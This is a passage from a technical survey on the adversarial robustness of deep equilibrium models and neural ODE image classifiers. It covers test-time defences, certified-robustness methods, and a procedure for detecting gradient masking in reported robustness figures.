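‖z̃ₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖f(z̃ₜ, x + δ) − f(z̃ₜ, x)‖ + ‖f(z̃ₜ, x) − f(zₜ, x)‖

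The first term on the right is new damage from the perturbed image, which enters at every iteration. The second is damage carried over from earlier iterations. The paper proposes one method for each.

To limit the carried-over damage, training computes the adversarial loss at a randomly chosen solver state instead of the last one. The solver can then stop early, which raises training speed to 30.6 images per second, from 24.0 with TRADES. Attacks moved the trained model's states less far from their clean path.

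The other method changes the image while the solver runs. It relies on the prediction entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to class j. The entropy is low when the model is confident. Under attack, it was higher than for the same clean image in about three quarters of cases. The method therefore lowers it during classification:

1. Run two solver iterations.
2. Take ten gradient steps on the image to lower the entropy of the prediction, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.
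3. Recompute the latest state from the altered image and continue.

With eight solver iterations, this means four rounds and forty gradient steps per image. Classification slows by a factor of about eight, from 94.9 to 11.7 images per second.

Yang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that links a dynamical system's entropy to its stability. That entropy measures how unpredictable the system's path is over time, not how uncertain the class prediction is. For any given image, a contractive layer sends every starting state to the same fixed point, so its dynamical entropy is zero even when the class prediction is uncertain.

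Lowering the prediction entropy H also makes the model more confident in whatever class it already favours. With two classes, let s be the log-odds of one of them and p its probability. Then dH/ds = −s·p(1 − p), so reducing H always pushes s away from zero and never across it. The update can help when an early state favours the right class and later states would have drifted to the wrong one, but it reinforces the error if the early state is already wrong. With ten classes the effect is less clear, but an attacker would still benefit from targeting the early states. In the experiments, entropy fell most at the third state, which was also where the strongest attack started.

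### Results of the two methods

The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The DEQs are the same size as ResNet-18 and classify from the second-to-last state. The PGD column shows accuracy under the strongest of 144 attacks on intermediate states.

| Training and model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| PGD-AT, DEQ | 77.89 | 49.45 | 47.58 |
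| PGD-AT, DEQ with image updates | 77.51 | 51.62 | 49.31 |
| PGD-AT, DEQ with random-state loss | 78.93 | 48.18 | 48.09 |
| PGD-AT, DEQ with both | 80.63 | 49.22 | 43.79 |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 81.47 | – | 49.14 |
| TRADES, DEQ | 74.92 | 50.46 | 50.33 |
| TRADES, DEQ with image updates | 73.80 | 51.41 | 50.52 |
| TRADES, DEQ with random-state loss | 77.64 | 51.10 | 49.64 |
| TRADES, DEQ with both | 78.89 | 55.18 | 51.50 |

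The best DEQ is 2.4 points more accurate than ResNet-18 under AutoAttack but 2.6 points less accurate on clean images. Without the new methods, the plain TRADES DEQ scored 50.33% under AutoAttack, 1.2 points above ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy was 6.5 points lower. A 1.2-point lead with that much loss of clean accuracy does not show that the DEQ is the better model.

The image updates and the random-state loss have no consistent effect on accuracy under AutoAttack. With PGD-AT, each raises accuracy on its own, by 1.7 and 0.5 points, but together they lower it by 3.8. With TRADES, the image updates raise accuracy by 0.2 points and the random-state loss lowers it by 0.7, but together they raise it by 1.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that TRADES suits the methods better because its penalty also compares clean and perturbed outputs. Differences between training runs could also explain much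 of the pattern.

A further ablation measured accuracy under the strongest intermediate PGD attack on the TRADES model with random-state loss. Without image updates, the model scored 51.10%. Ten gradient steps after every second iteration gave 55.18%, while a single step after every iteration gave 54.67% and ran almost three times as fast. When the update came only after the eighth iteration, accuracy stayed near 52.8% with either one step or twenty. Updating early and often therefore matters more than taking many steps per update, which fits the idea that the updates fix the prediction before it drifts.

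### Did the attack differentiate through the updates?

Updating the image during classification makes the model a test-time defence, and such defences have a poor record. Croce and colleagues re-attacked nine of them, including SODEF, and found that all nine were less robust than reported. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%. Four of the nine made an already robust underlying network less robust.

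An attacker facing such a defence needs to know how changing the image changes the updates. One gradient step turns x into x′ = x − β∇H(x), where β is the step size, so the derivative of x′ with respect to x is I − β∇²H. An attack that treats the update as a constant approximates this derivative as I. *TARO* criticised this shortcut in attacks on purification defences.

Yang and colleagues' intermediate-state attacks treat the starting state as a constant, so the gradient omits any image updates made before that state. Yang and colleagues also decided against BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which replaces a hard-to-differentiate step with a simpler function during backpropagation. They call it unnecessary because their defence acts only on the forward pass. BPDA is unnecessary if the attack differentiates the updates exactly, but they do not describe doing that.

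Their transfer experiments suggest that the attack made little use of the updates. The TRADES model with both methods kept 55.18% accuracy on images crafted against the full defence and 55.19% on images crafted against the same model without the updates. The updates still affect the outcome, because accuracy on the second set falls to 51.10% without them. An attacker who could predict the updates should be able to recover some of that four-point difference.

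Among the other attacks, APGD lowered the score to 53.29%, and Square was much weaker than the gradient-based attacks, which suggests the gradients were not grossly misleading. But none of these attacks was designed to counter the updates. The 51.50% is therefore best read as an upper bound, which an adaptive attack might lower, and a fall of 2.4 points would erase the lead over ResNet-18.

### Lyapunov-stable fixed points

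In *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2024) apply an idea similar to SODEF's to DEQs. They use Lyapunov theory to make the fixed points stable, so that the model resists small disturbances of its initial state. They also make the layers after the stability module orthogonal, to keep the fixed points of different images from lying too close together. They report better robustness under well-known attacks and a further gain from adversarial training.

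Stability of this kind does not address the usual attack on a DEQ, which moves the fixed point and leaves the solver's starting state alone. If each application of the layer shrinks distances between states by a factor r < 1, and a change in x can move the layer's output by at most K times as much, then

‖z*(x + δ) − z*(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖/(1 − r)

Stability limits r, the layer's sensitivity to its hidden state, but not K, its sensitivity to the input image. With r = 0.5 and K = 3, the fixed point can move six times as far as the image, even if the solver reaches it reliably. A gain in measured robustness therefore needs another explanation, and attacking the intermediate states would be a good way to check the gain.

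### Distance from the best ordinary networks

No adversarially trained DEQ from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on the 51.50%. Ordinary networks now score much higher. The WRN-70-16 in the re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues had already scored 66.56% under AutoAttack at the same limit, and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

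These networks are much larger than the DEQs and were trained on many more images than CIFAR-10 provides, so the gap does not measure the effect of architecture alone. Closing the gap with a DEQ would require a lot of computation. At the 35.4 images per second that Yang and colleagues reported for DEQ-Large, one pass over a million extra images would take nearly eight hours.

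## Can the robustness of these layers be proved?

Robustness has been proved for both kinds of layer, but only for restricted designs and mostly for small perturbations. Such a proof, called a certificate, bounds the effect of every perturbation up to a given size. It does not depend on searching for a harmful perturbation, so a solver that gives an attacker inaccurate gradients cannot inflate the result. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because the proof may be too loose to cover some safe images.

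### A radius from a Lipschitz constant

Let g(x) be the vector of class scores, with Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. The lead of class i over class j is the product of g(x) with a vector that has 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so a perturbation δ changes the lead by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

R = (lead of the top class over the second) / (√2·L)

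With a lead of 1 and L = 4, R is about 0.18. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change R, because the lead and L both grow tenfold.

Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.18 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about a tenth of that size.

### Monotone DEQs

To get L for a DEQ, we need to know how far the fixed point moves when the image changes. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, made this tractable by restricting the layer to

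z* = σ(Wz* + Ux + b)

and requiring uᵀ(I − W)u ≥ m‖u‖² for every vector u and some m > 0. To meet this condition throughout training, they built W from two unrestricted matrices A and B:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

With this W, uᵀ(I − W)u equals m‖u‖² + ‖Au‖², because the B − Bᵀ term cancels out. The condition allows layers on which plain iteration diverges, such as the earlier example f(z, x) = −1.5z + x, where I − W is 2.5 and so m can be 2.5. A solver that moves the state only 40% of the way to f(z, x) at each update reaches that layer's fixed point, 0.4x, in one step.

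The condition also bounds the movement of the fixed point:

1. Activations such as ReLU never decrease and have slope at most 1. For any two numbers a and b, the squared change (σ(a) − σ(b))² is therefore at most (σ(a) − σ(b))(a − b).
2. Let d be the difference between the fixed points for x + δ and x. Adding up the first inequality over all entries gives ‖d‖² ≤ dᵀ(Wd + Uδ).
3. By the condition on W, dᵀWd ≤ (1 − m)‖d‖², so m‖d‖² ≤ dᵀUδ ≤ ‖d‖·‖U‖·‖δ‖.
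4. Dividing by m‖d‖ gives ‖d‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)·‖δ‖.

Setting δ = 0 shows that a layer cannot have two fixed points for the same image. The factor ‖U‖/m is the Lipschitz bound that Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter give in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (2021). They point out that this bound depends only on m and the input weights, whereas bounds for ordinary networks weaken as depth grows. If ‖U‖ = 3, m = 0.5 and the output layer has norm 1, then L is at most 6 and a lead of 1 certifies a radius of 0.12.

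Winston and Kolter reported only clean accuracy. Their largest model, with about a million parameters, reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10, while a neural ODE of similar size peaked at 59.9% before training diverged. Standard DEQs with the same structure as their small models diverged within a few epochs, even with 300 iterations of Broyden's method.

### Weighted and ℓ∞ conditions

The monotone condition excludes some harmless layers. Suppose the second hidden unit depends only on the image, and the first adds four times the second unit's value to its own input, so that W has rows (0, 4) and (0, 0). This is an ordinary two-layer network, so its fixed point exists. But for u = (1, 1), uᵀ(I − W)u is −2, so the condition fails. If we weight the second unit's terms by a factor above 4, the expression becomes positive for every nonzero u, and the uniqueness proof still works because the activation acts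 on each unit separately.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, let the model learn such weights. The user chooses a Lipschitz constant before training, and the parameterisation keeps the network within it. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, proved that monotone DEQs and several popular Lipschitz-limited layers for ordinary networks are special cases of this family. An ordinary certified network built from these layers can therefore be rewritten as a certified DEQ, so a certificate alone does not show that the equilibrium added any robustness. The best DEQ in this family is at least as good as the best of these ordinary networks.

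Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, worked in the ℓ∞ norm, which avoids the loss from converting an ℓ2 radius. They used the ℓ∞ counterpart of the logarithmic norm described earlier. For each row of W, add the diagonal entry, with its sign, to the absolute values of the other entries, and let μ be the largest total. If μ < 1, a ReLU layer has a unique fixed point, and no entry of it moves by more than

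‖U‖∞·ε / (1 − μ)

where ‖U‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values in U. For f(z, x) = −1.5z + x, μ is −1.5 and the factor is 1/2.5 = 0.4, the exact derivative. For image layers the bound is usually looser, since ‖U‖∞ adds up every weight in a row as if all the pixels conspired.

More computation gives tighter bounds. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) describes the layer with polynomial inequalities and bounds the effect of the worst perturbation with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The most precise method certified the most of the first 100 test images but took 1,350 seconds per image, while a method that computed one Lipschitz bound certified the fewest and took 1,500 seconds in total. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, no method certified any of the images, and PGD fooled the network on 85% of them.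 The network's true robust accuracy at that limit is therefore between 0% and 15%.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each pixel and passes the ranges through the layers, giving a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. If the lower bound for the true class's score is above the upper bounds for all the others, no input within the pixel ranges can change the label. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used the method to train ordinary networks. The bounds are loose for a general network, but training on them makes the network adapt until they are tight.

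In a DEQ, the bounds are themselves a fixed point. Let W₊ and W₋ hold the positive and negative entries of W, and define U₊ and U₋ in the same way. The upper bound on the state solves

z_up = σ(W₊z_up + W₋z_low + U₊x_up + U₋x_low + b)

and the lower bound solves the same equation with "up" and "low" exchanged. A solver can find both at once by treating them as one DEQ with a state twice as large. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, gave a parameterisation, IBP-MonDEQ, under which this solution always exists and is unique.

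Interval bounds can be far too wide. Take f(z, x) = −0.9z + x with x between 0.9 and 1.1. The true fixed point, x/1.9, lies between 0.47 and 0.58. The interval equations pair the highest x with the lowest z, although the two never occur together, and give a range of −0.47 to 1.53, which is 19 times as wide. In higher dimensions, the interval iteration can diverge even when the DEQ converges. If W has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.6), its norm is 0.85. The interval version uses the absolute values of the entries, so their signs can't cancel, and its norm is 1.2.

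In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) forced both systems to converge. After each update, they replaced W with the nearest orthogonal matrix and divided it by √n, where n is the number of inputs to each hidden unit. This nearly removes the feedback that makes the layer a DEQ. In a fully connected layer with 400 hidden units, the norm of W becomes at most 1/20, so one application of the layer comes close to the fixed point. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. CNN-7 is an ordinary seven-layer convolutional network with as many parameters as CerDEQ.

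| Model | Training epochs | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 70 | 31.2 |
| CerDEQ | 70 | 32.8 |
| IBP-MonDEQ | 280 | 33.1 |
| CerDEQ | 200 | 35.3 |

The fair comparison with an ordinary network is at 70 epochs, where the DEQ leads by 1.6 points. On Tiny ImageNet, CerDEQ certified 5.55% of images at the same limit. Li and colleagues call this an improvement of nearly 20% over ordinary networks, but the difference is about one percentage point. Both kinds of network lose a lot of accuracy on clean images in exchange for provable robustness. CNN-7 classified only 43.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against roughly 80% for networks of similar size after ordinary adversarial training.

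Another way to bound a fixed point is to guess a range and check it. For f(z, x) = 0.5z + x with x between 0.9 and 1.1, we might guess that z lies between 1.7 and 2.3. Applying the layer once to this range gives 1.75 to 2.25. Because the new range lies inside the guess and the layer is contractive, every fixed point must be in the new range. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) applies similar reasoning to monotone DEQs, using the solver's iterations and shapes more flexible than intervals.

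### Randomised smoothing

All these methods require a special form of layer, and none of them has certified a DEQ on full-size ImageNet. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability at least p under this noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

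changes the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Sampling can only estimate p, so the program uses a lower confidence bound and the certificate fails with a small probability that the user sets.

The method needs about 10,000 predictions per image, and a DEQ must solve for a new fixed point for each one. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, measured 12.89 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 88.33 seconds per ImageNet image. At those speeds, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 36 hours, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 51 days.

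Gao and colleagues save time by starting each solve from the state reached for the previous noisy copy. The copies resemble one another, so a solver that needs 50 iterations from zero might need five. But the formula for R requires independent predictions, and this shortcut makes each prediction depend on the one before. If the solver did nothing, it would repeat its first answer 10,000 times, and the model would appear perfectly confident. To correct for this, they rerun a small random sample of the copies from zero, count how often the quick answer was the top class but the full answer was not, and discard the same share of the top-class votes. With 9,500 votes out of 10,000 and an error rate of 2%, the count falls to 9,310, and at σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 0.82 to 0.74 before the allowance for sampling error.

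The method certified images up to seven times as fast with almost no loss of certified accuracy, and it worked on ImageNet. Its guarantee is not specific to equilibrium layers, because the robustness comes from the noise, which would also protect an ordinary network. The method also works much better for ℓ2 perturbations than for ℓ∞ ones. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.74 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations less than half the size of the usual limit.

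### Guaranteed convergence without a robustness certificate

The Lipschitz constant in Sato and Iiduka's Lipschitz multiscale DEQ describes only how the layer responds to its hidden state. Their calculation guarantees convergence but does not certify robustness, because it leaves out the path from the image into the layer and so does not limit how far the fixed point moves when the image changes.

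As shown earlier, that movement is at most K‖δ‖/(1 − r), where r is the constant they control and K is the sensitivity to the image. One of their settings gives r = 0.86, which multiplies K by 7.1. Their strictest gives r = 0.03, which multiplies K by 1.03, and its clean accuracy is 90.47%, against 93.23% for the unrestricted model. With bounds on K and on the output layer, either setting would give a certificate. The strictest looks promising for this because it loses less than three points of accuracy.

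### Verified training for neural ODEs

An adaptive solver makes a neural ODE hard to verify. Over a set of perturbed images, the solver's error estimate is a range, so the next step could have infinitely many possible lengths, each leading to another range of possible steps. A proof that assumes the solver takes the same steps as it does on the clean image would be invalid, because the attack on step lengths described earlier can change them.

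*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri et al., 2023), which introduced that attack, replaces the step-size rule with one that still adapts but can only keep the step length the same or change it by a fixed factor. All possible solver paths then use a discrete set of times and step lengths, and many of them reach the same time with the same step length.

A solver that covers the interval from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or 1/32, in any order, has about 47 million possible step sequences but at most 160 combinations of current time and next step length. The verifier treats these combinations as nodes of a graph. For each node it keeps one set of bounds that covers every state the solver could have there, whichever path it took. It passes the bounds along the edges until time 1 and then checks the class scores as in interval propagation.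 Merging the paths loosens the bounds, but it reduces the running time from exponential in the integration time T to roughly T²·log²T. The calculation is fast enough to repeat during training, so the network can learn weights that are easy to verify.

The image experiments used MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain small greyscale pictures. Certification had already scaled much further for ordinary networks, which Gowal and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet in 2018.

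### Forward invariance

*FI-ODE* (2022) proves forward invariance, a property of the differential equation itself. A set of states is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. To prove this, it is enough to check that the dynamics never point outwards at the set's boundary. The method was designed largely for control problems, where the set contains the safe states, but it also works for classification, where the set contains the states in which the true class scores highest.

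Let s be the lead of the true class, so the decision boundary is s = 0. Suppose ds/dt is at least κ everywhere on the boundary for the clean image, and a perturbation of size ε changes ds/dt by at most Lε. Then the true class cannot lose its lead while ε < κ/L. With κ = 0.5 and L = 4, the guaranteed radius is 0.125. Unlike LyaNet's similar bound, this one requires its condition to hold only on the boundary.

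A computer can check only finitely many boundary states, so the proof also has to cover the gaps between them. If every boundary state lies within 0.1 of a checked one and ds/dt changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, ds/dt can be up to 0.3 lower between the checked states than at them. The guaranteed κ then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the radius to 0.05. The number of checks grows exponentially with the dimension of the boundary. For ten class scores that add up to one, the boundary between two classes has eight dimensions, and ten points in each direction would require 100 million checks. The method therefore suits a small state with one entry per class much better than a feature map with thousands of entries.

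Luo and colleagues object that such methods fix the region in advance and impose stability on all of it, which can constrain the dynamics too much or too little. Their own Zubov-Net does not certify a trained network either, because its safe radius is derived on the assumption that training satisfies Zubov's equation exactly.

### Exact solutions and computed outputs

Most of these proofs concern an exact fixed point or trajectory, but the deployed model returns its solver's approximation. For a DEQ, the error is easy to bound if the layer is contractive. If applying the layer once more would change the state by ρ, the state's distance e from the fixed point is at most ρ/(1 − r), where r < 1 is the layer's contraction factor. With r = 0.9 and ρ = 0.001, e is at most 0.01.

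This error affects the clean and the perturbed image, so the certified radius becomes

R = (lead − 2√2·‖V‖·e) / (√2·L)

where V is the output layer. For a lead of 1, L = 4, ‖V‖ = 1 and e = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.177 to 0.172. With e = 0.25, it falls to 0.05. The value of e must hold for every image in the ε-ball, so a solver that stops at an iteration limit without reaching its tolerance invalidates the proof.

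Rounding the weights causes a similar loss. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies monotone DEQs stored at low precision, where the guarantees that remain again depend on the margin m. If rounding changes W by a matrix of norm 0.1, a layer with m = 0.5 still has m of at least 0.4. Its fixed point remains unique, but the bound ‖U‖/m grows by up to a quarter.

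With a coarse step, a neural ODE's solver can violate a bound proved for the exact equation. In the earlier example dz/dt = −3z, exact trajectories that start between −1 and 1 stay there, but a single Euler step of length 1 takes the state from 1 to −2. A forward-invariance proof for the equation therefore needs either a separate bound on the solver's error or a proof for the solver's own steps. The graph method of Zeqiri and colleagues provides such a proof for the solver's steps by bounding every sequence of steps their solver can take.

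Standard randomised smoothing avoids this gap because it treats the whole program as the classifier, so the proof holds even if the solver never converges. Gao and colleagues' faster version doesn't need an exact fixed point either, because it compares its answers with those of the standard DEQ, started from zero with its usual solver settings.

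## How can a reader tell whether a reported robustness figure is real?

Most neural ODEs and DEQs have no robustness certificate, so the evidence for their robustness is that some attack failed. The attack may have failed because the model is robust or because the attack was weak, and a developer's claim that the attack was adaptive doesn't settle which. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though their developers had all tried adaptive attacks. A reader can find some of the evidence for a weak or strong attack in a paper's results table, but the rest requires running the model.

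### Warning signs in a results table

Some results are impossible if the attack works. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. A white-box attacker can also ignore the gradient, so a gradient-free attack should not succeed more often than a white-box one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat such a result as strong evidence of gradient masking in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for evaluating defences.

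| Warning sign | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy above clean accuracy | DEQ with eight forward iterations: 79.97% under PGD, 78.24% clean | Gradient with the wrong sign |
| Gradient-free attack beats PGD | SOBlock: 11.68% under SPSA, 62.35% under PGD²⁰ | Masked gradient |
| Accuracy keeps falling with more PGD steps | SONet: 61.62% after 20 steps, 24.25% after 1,000 | Unfinished attack |
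| Robustness with only one type of solver | SOBlock: 0% with Euler's method, 71.20% with Dopri5 | Gradient distorted by the solver, or different trained weights |
| Robustness only at a long integration time | SODEF: 4.52% at T = 6, 82.81% at T = 10 | Vanishing gradient |
| One-step attack beats a many-step attack | ResNet-18 in the Zubov-Net tests: 30.99% under FGSM, 51.97% under PGD | Badly tuned PGD |

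Another check uses very large perturbations. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so accuracy must fall to the level of guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If a paper's plot of accuracy against perturbation size levels off well above that, the attack has failed.

A robustness figure can be inflated even if the table shows none of these signs. The early-exit DEQ had an unremarkable score under standard PGD, but its accuracy fell sharply when the attack targeted an earlier solver state. Readers should also check that the baselines use corrected scores for old defences, as Carlini and colleagues ask of developers. For example, a paper should no longer credit SODEF with its original AutoAttack score.

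### A test procedure

The steps below check the gradient first because every later gradient attack depends on it. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are specific to solvers. The rest come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues and from six recommendations in the SODEF re-evaluation, where Croce and colleagues extended that checklist to defences that iterate during classification.

1. Record the solver, its tolerance and its iteration limit. For each attacked image, also record the steps taken and the final residual. A DEQ that converges on clean images may not converge on attacked ones, and the implicit gradient is then wrong. For a neural ODE, the log shows whether the attack is changing the steps. Huang and colleagues found that at a tolerance of 0.01 one step boundary moved from 0.827 to 0.789 over 1,000 PGD iterations. If the solver controls one error for a whole batch, test the images singly too.

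2. Compare the attack's gradient with finite differences, as in the example below. This can reveal a wrong sign before any attack runs.

3. Differentiate the steps the solver actually took. If the step-size rule is hard to differentiate, save the accepted steps, repeat them with a fixed-step solver and backpropagate through that run. Croce and colleagues left an adaptive step size out of the gradient for one purification defence and found that including it did not help. Their attack, which also averaged over noise, cut that defence's accuracy from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%. This is only one case, and step 2 shows whether the shortcut is safe for another model.

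4. Vary the tolerance separately for attacker and defender. For example, craft images at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, then test each set at all three tolerances. If images crafted at 0.001 do more damage to a model running at 0.1 than images crafted at 0.1, the loose solver was hiding the better attack. The score for each defender's tolerance is the lowest accuracy over all the attacker's choices. It is worth varying the method as well, since *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* found differences in robust accuracy between solvers of the same order.

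5. Attack intermediate states. The gradient from the final state may have vanished or may miss the states that the model uses. Against one purification defence, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, which helped to cut its accuracy to 3.7%.

6. If the model is random, first fix the noise and check that the attack succeeds. Then restore the noise and average the gradient over more and more runs until accuracy stops falling. Croce and colleagues measured 58.4% for one random defence and 56.4% with its random seed fixed, so the noise accounted for only about two points.

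7. Transfer high-confidence attacks from the same model with the solver layer removed. These attacks need no gradient through the solver. Keep the perturbation with the highest loss for each image, even if it did not fool the source model. A DEQ has no separate solver layer to remove, but the same weights applied a fixed number of times could serve as the source. A transfer attack cannot replace a direct one. One purification defence kept 56.0% accuracy against transferred images and 43.8% against a direct attack, which was below the 49.3% of the network it was meant to protect.

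8. Run gradient-free attacks on the model with and without its solver layer. Use Square, which needs class scores, and also an attack that needs only the predicted label, such as RayS. The label-only attack matters when the scores saturate, as they may in a strongly contractive layer. Croce and colleagues examined a defence that raises the classifier's confidence in its own answer, which causes numerical problems for PGD and Square alike. Its developers reported 79.2% accuracy, but RayS cut this to 66.6%, the same as for the undefended network.

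An attack also needs enough computation. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while gradient-free attacks often need more than 100,000 queries. They advise doubling the number of iterations to check that the success rate does not rise. The SPSA attack that broke SOBlock was far shorter, so its success is strong evidence that SOBlock is not robust, but a failure would have been little evidence that it is. Gradient-free attacks of that period also did badly against randomized models, so a neural SDE's high score under the Square attack is weak evidence of robustness.

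A new attack should first break a model known to be weak, such as a DEQ trained on clean images with the same solver. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

The attacker must know about the defence throughout the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of it, and by that standard the tests of random solver tolerances described earlier are not evidence of white-box robustness. The defender may still draw a new random tolerance for each image, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from.

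### A finite-difference check by hand

For example, suppose a neural ODE layer solves dz/dt = −2z² from z(0) = x with two Euler steps of length 0.5. Each step replaces z with z − z². For x = 0.8, the state goes from 0.8 to 0.16 and then to 0.1344.

To estimate the derivative of the output, run the layer at x = 0.81 and x = 0.79. The outputs are 0.1302 and 0.1384, so the estimate is

(0.1302 − 0.1384) / 0.02 = −0.41

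Backpropagation through the two steps gives (1 − 2·0.8)(1 − 2·0.16) = −0.408, which agrees. The adjoint method, solved accurately backwards from the output 0.1344, gives +0.53 and recovers a starting value of 0.18 instead of 0.8. An attacker who wants to raise the output should lower x, but following the adjoint gradient would raise it.

The check can also detect a change in the solver's steps. Suppose the solver takes two steps when x is at most 0.8 and four steps of 0.25 when x is larger. The output then jumps from 0.134 to 0.254 at x = 0.8. Shifting x by 0.01 in each direction from that point gives a slope estimate of 5.8, and shifting it by 0.001 gives about 60. For a smooth function, the estimate settles as the shift shrinks. An estimate that grows tenfold when the shift shrinks tenfold indicates a jump, which an attacker cannot detect from any gradient.

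Checking the full attack gradient for a CIFAR-10 image against finite differences takes 6,144 model runs, two for each of the image's 3,072 pixel values. A faster check picks perhaps 20 random directions, measures the slope along each one, and compares it with the dot product of the attack gradient and that direction. The check should use 64-bit arithmetic so that rounding errors don't hide the small differences. It should also use the margin between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, which can round to zero when the model is very confident.

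### What AutoAttack can establish

Low robust accuracy under AutoAttack refutes a robustness claim for any model, but high robust accuracy is much weaker evidence for a solver-based model. Three of the four attacks use whatever gradient the model's code returns, which may come from the adjoint method or an unconverged fixed point. AutoAttack tunes its own step size, but it does not select a better gradient or search for vulnerable intermediate states. The fourth attack, Square, uses no gradients, but it can fail when the model's output scores are saturated.

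AutoAttack can be weaker than ordinary PGD on these models. Yang and colleagues ran both attacks on the early-exit DEQ with the same intermediate gradient estimate. Its accuracy was 39.19% under ten-step PGD and 55.47% under AutoAttack.

Reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound for ordinary networks too. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested nearly 50 defended models and reported lower robust accuracy on all of them than existing attacks had found, with about a tenth of the iterations. Their attack uses its early successes to choose starting points and drops images that seem too hard to attack.

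### Would RobustBench admit these models?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced it, set three conditions for entry, which still stood in the 2021 version. A model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, and its forward pass must be fully deterministic and must not contain an optimisation loop. These conditions are meant to exclude models that make standard attacks fail without being more robust.

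Under these rules, a neural ODE with a few fixed steps appears to qualify, since it amounts to a residual network with shared weights. A neural SDE does not qualify because it is random, and neither does the DEQ that adjusts the image by gradient steps during classification, because those steps are an optimisation loop. SODEF with a long integration time may fail the first condition in practice if its gradient vanishes.

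It is less clear whether the third rule excludes ordinary DEQs and adaptive neural ODEs. Read literally, it would admit them, because a root-finder or an ODE solver does not necessarily minimise anything. But the 2022 re-evaluation, which shares two authors with the leaderboard paper, describes implicit layers as defining inference as an optimisation process, and on that reading the rule excludes them. The stated reason for the rule is that a loop makes backpropagation very difficult or extremely compute-intensive, which is hardly true of a DEQ that stops after eight iterations.

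The leaderboard's developers planned to lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests existed, so the rules may have changed since 2021. They also built a warning into AutoAttack for results that may be unreliable, and welcomed adaptive attacks from others, especially on models that trigger it. A solver-based model still needs the checks above even if it doesn't trigger the warning.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

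Recent guidance has begun to grade the attacks used to test robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs many attacks on a varied set of models under the same constraints. It keeps the best perturbation each attack finds within its budget, whereas many libraries return the last one. For each model, it plots accuracy against perturbation size for every attack and takes the lowest accuracy at each size as a reference curve. It scores each attack based on the area between the attack's curve and this reference, and combines the scores across models.

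*TARO* (2026) supports step 3 of the procedure by arguing that a white-box attack must differentiate through any optimisation the defence runs.

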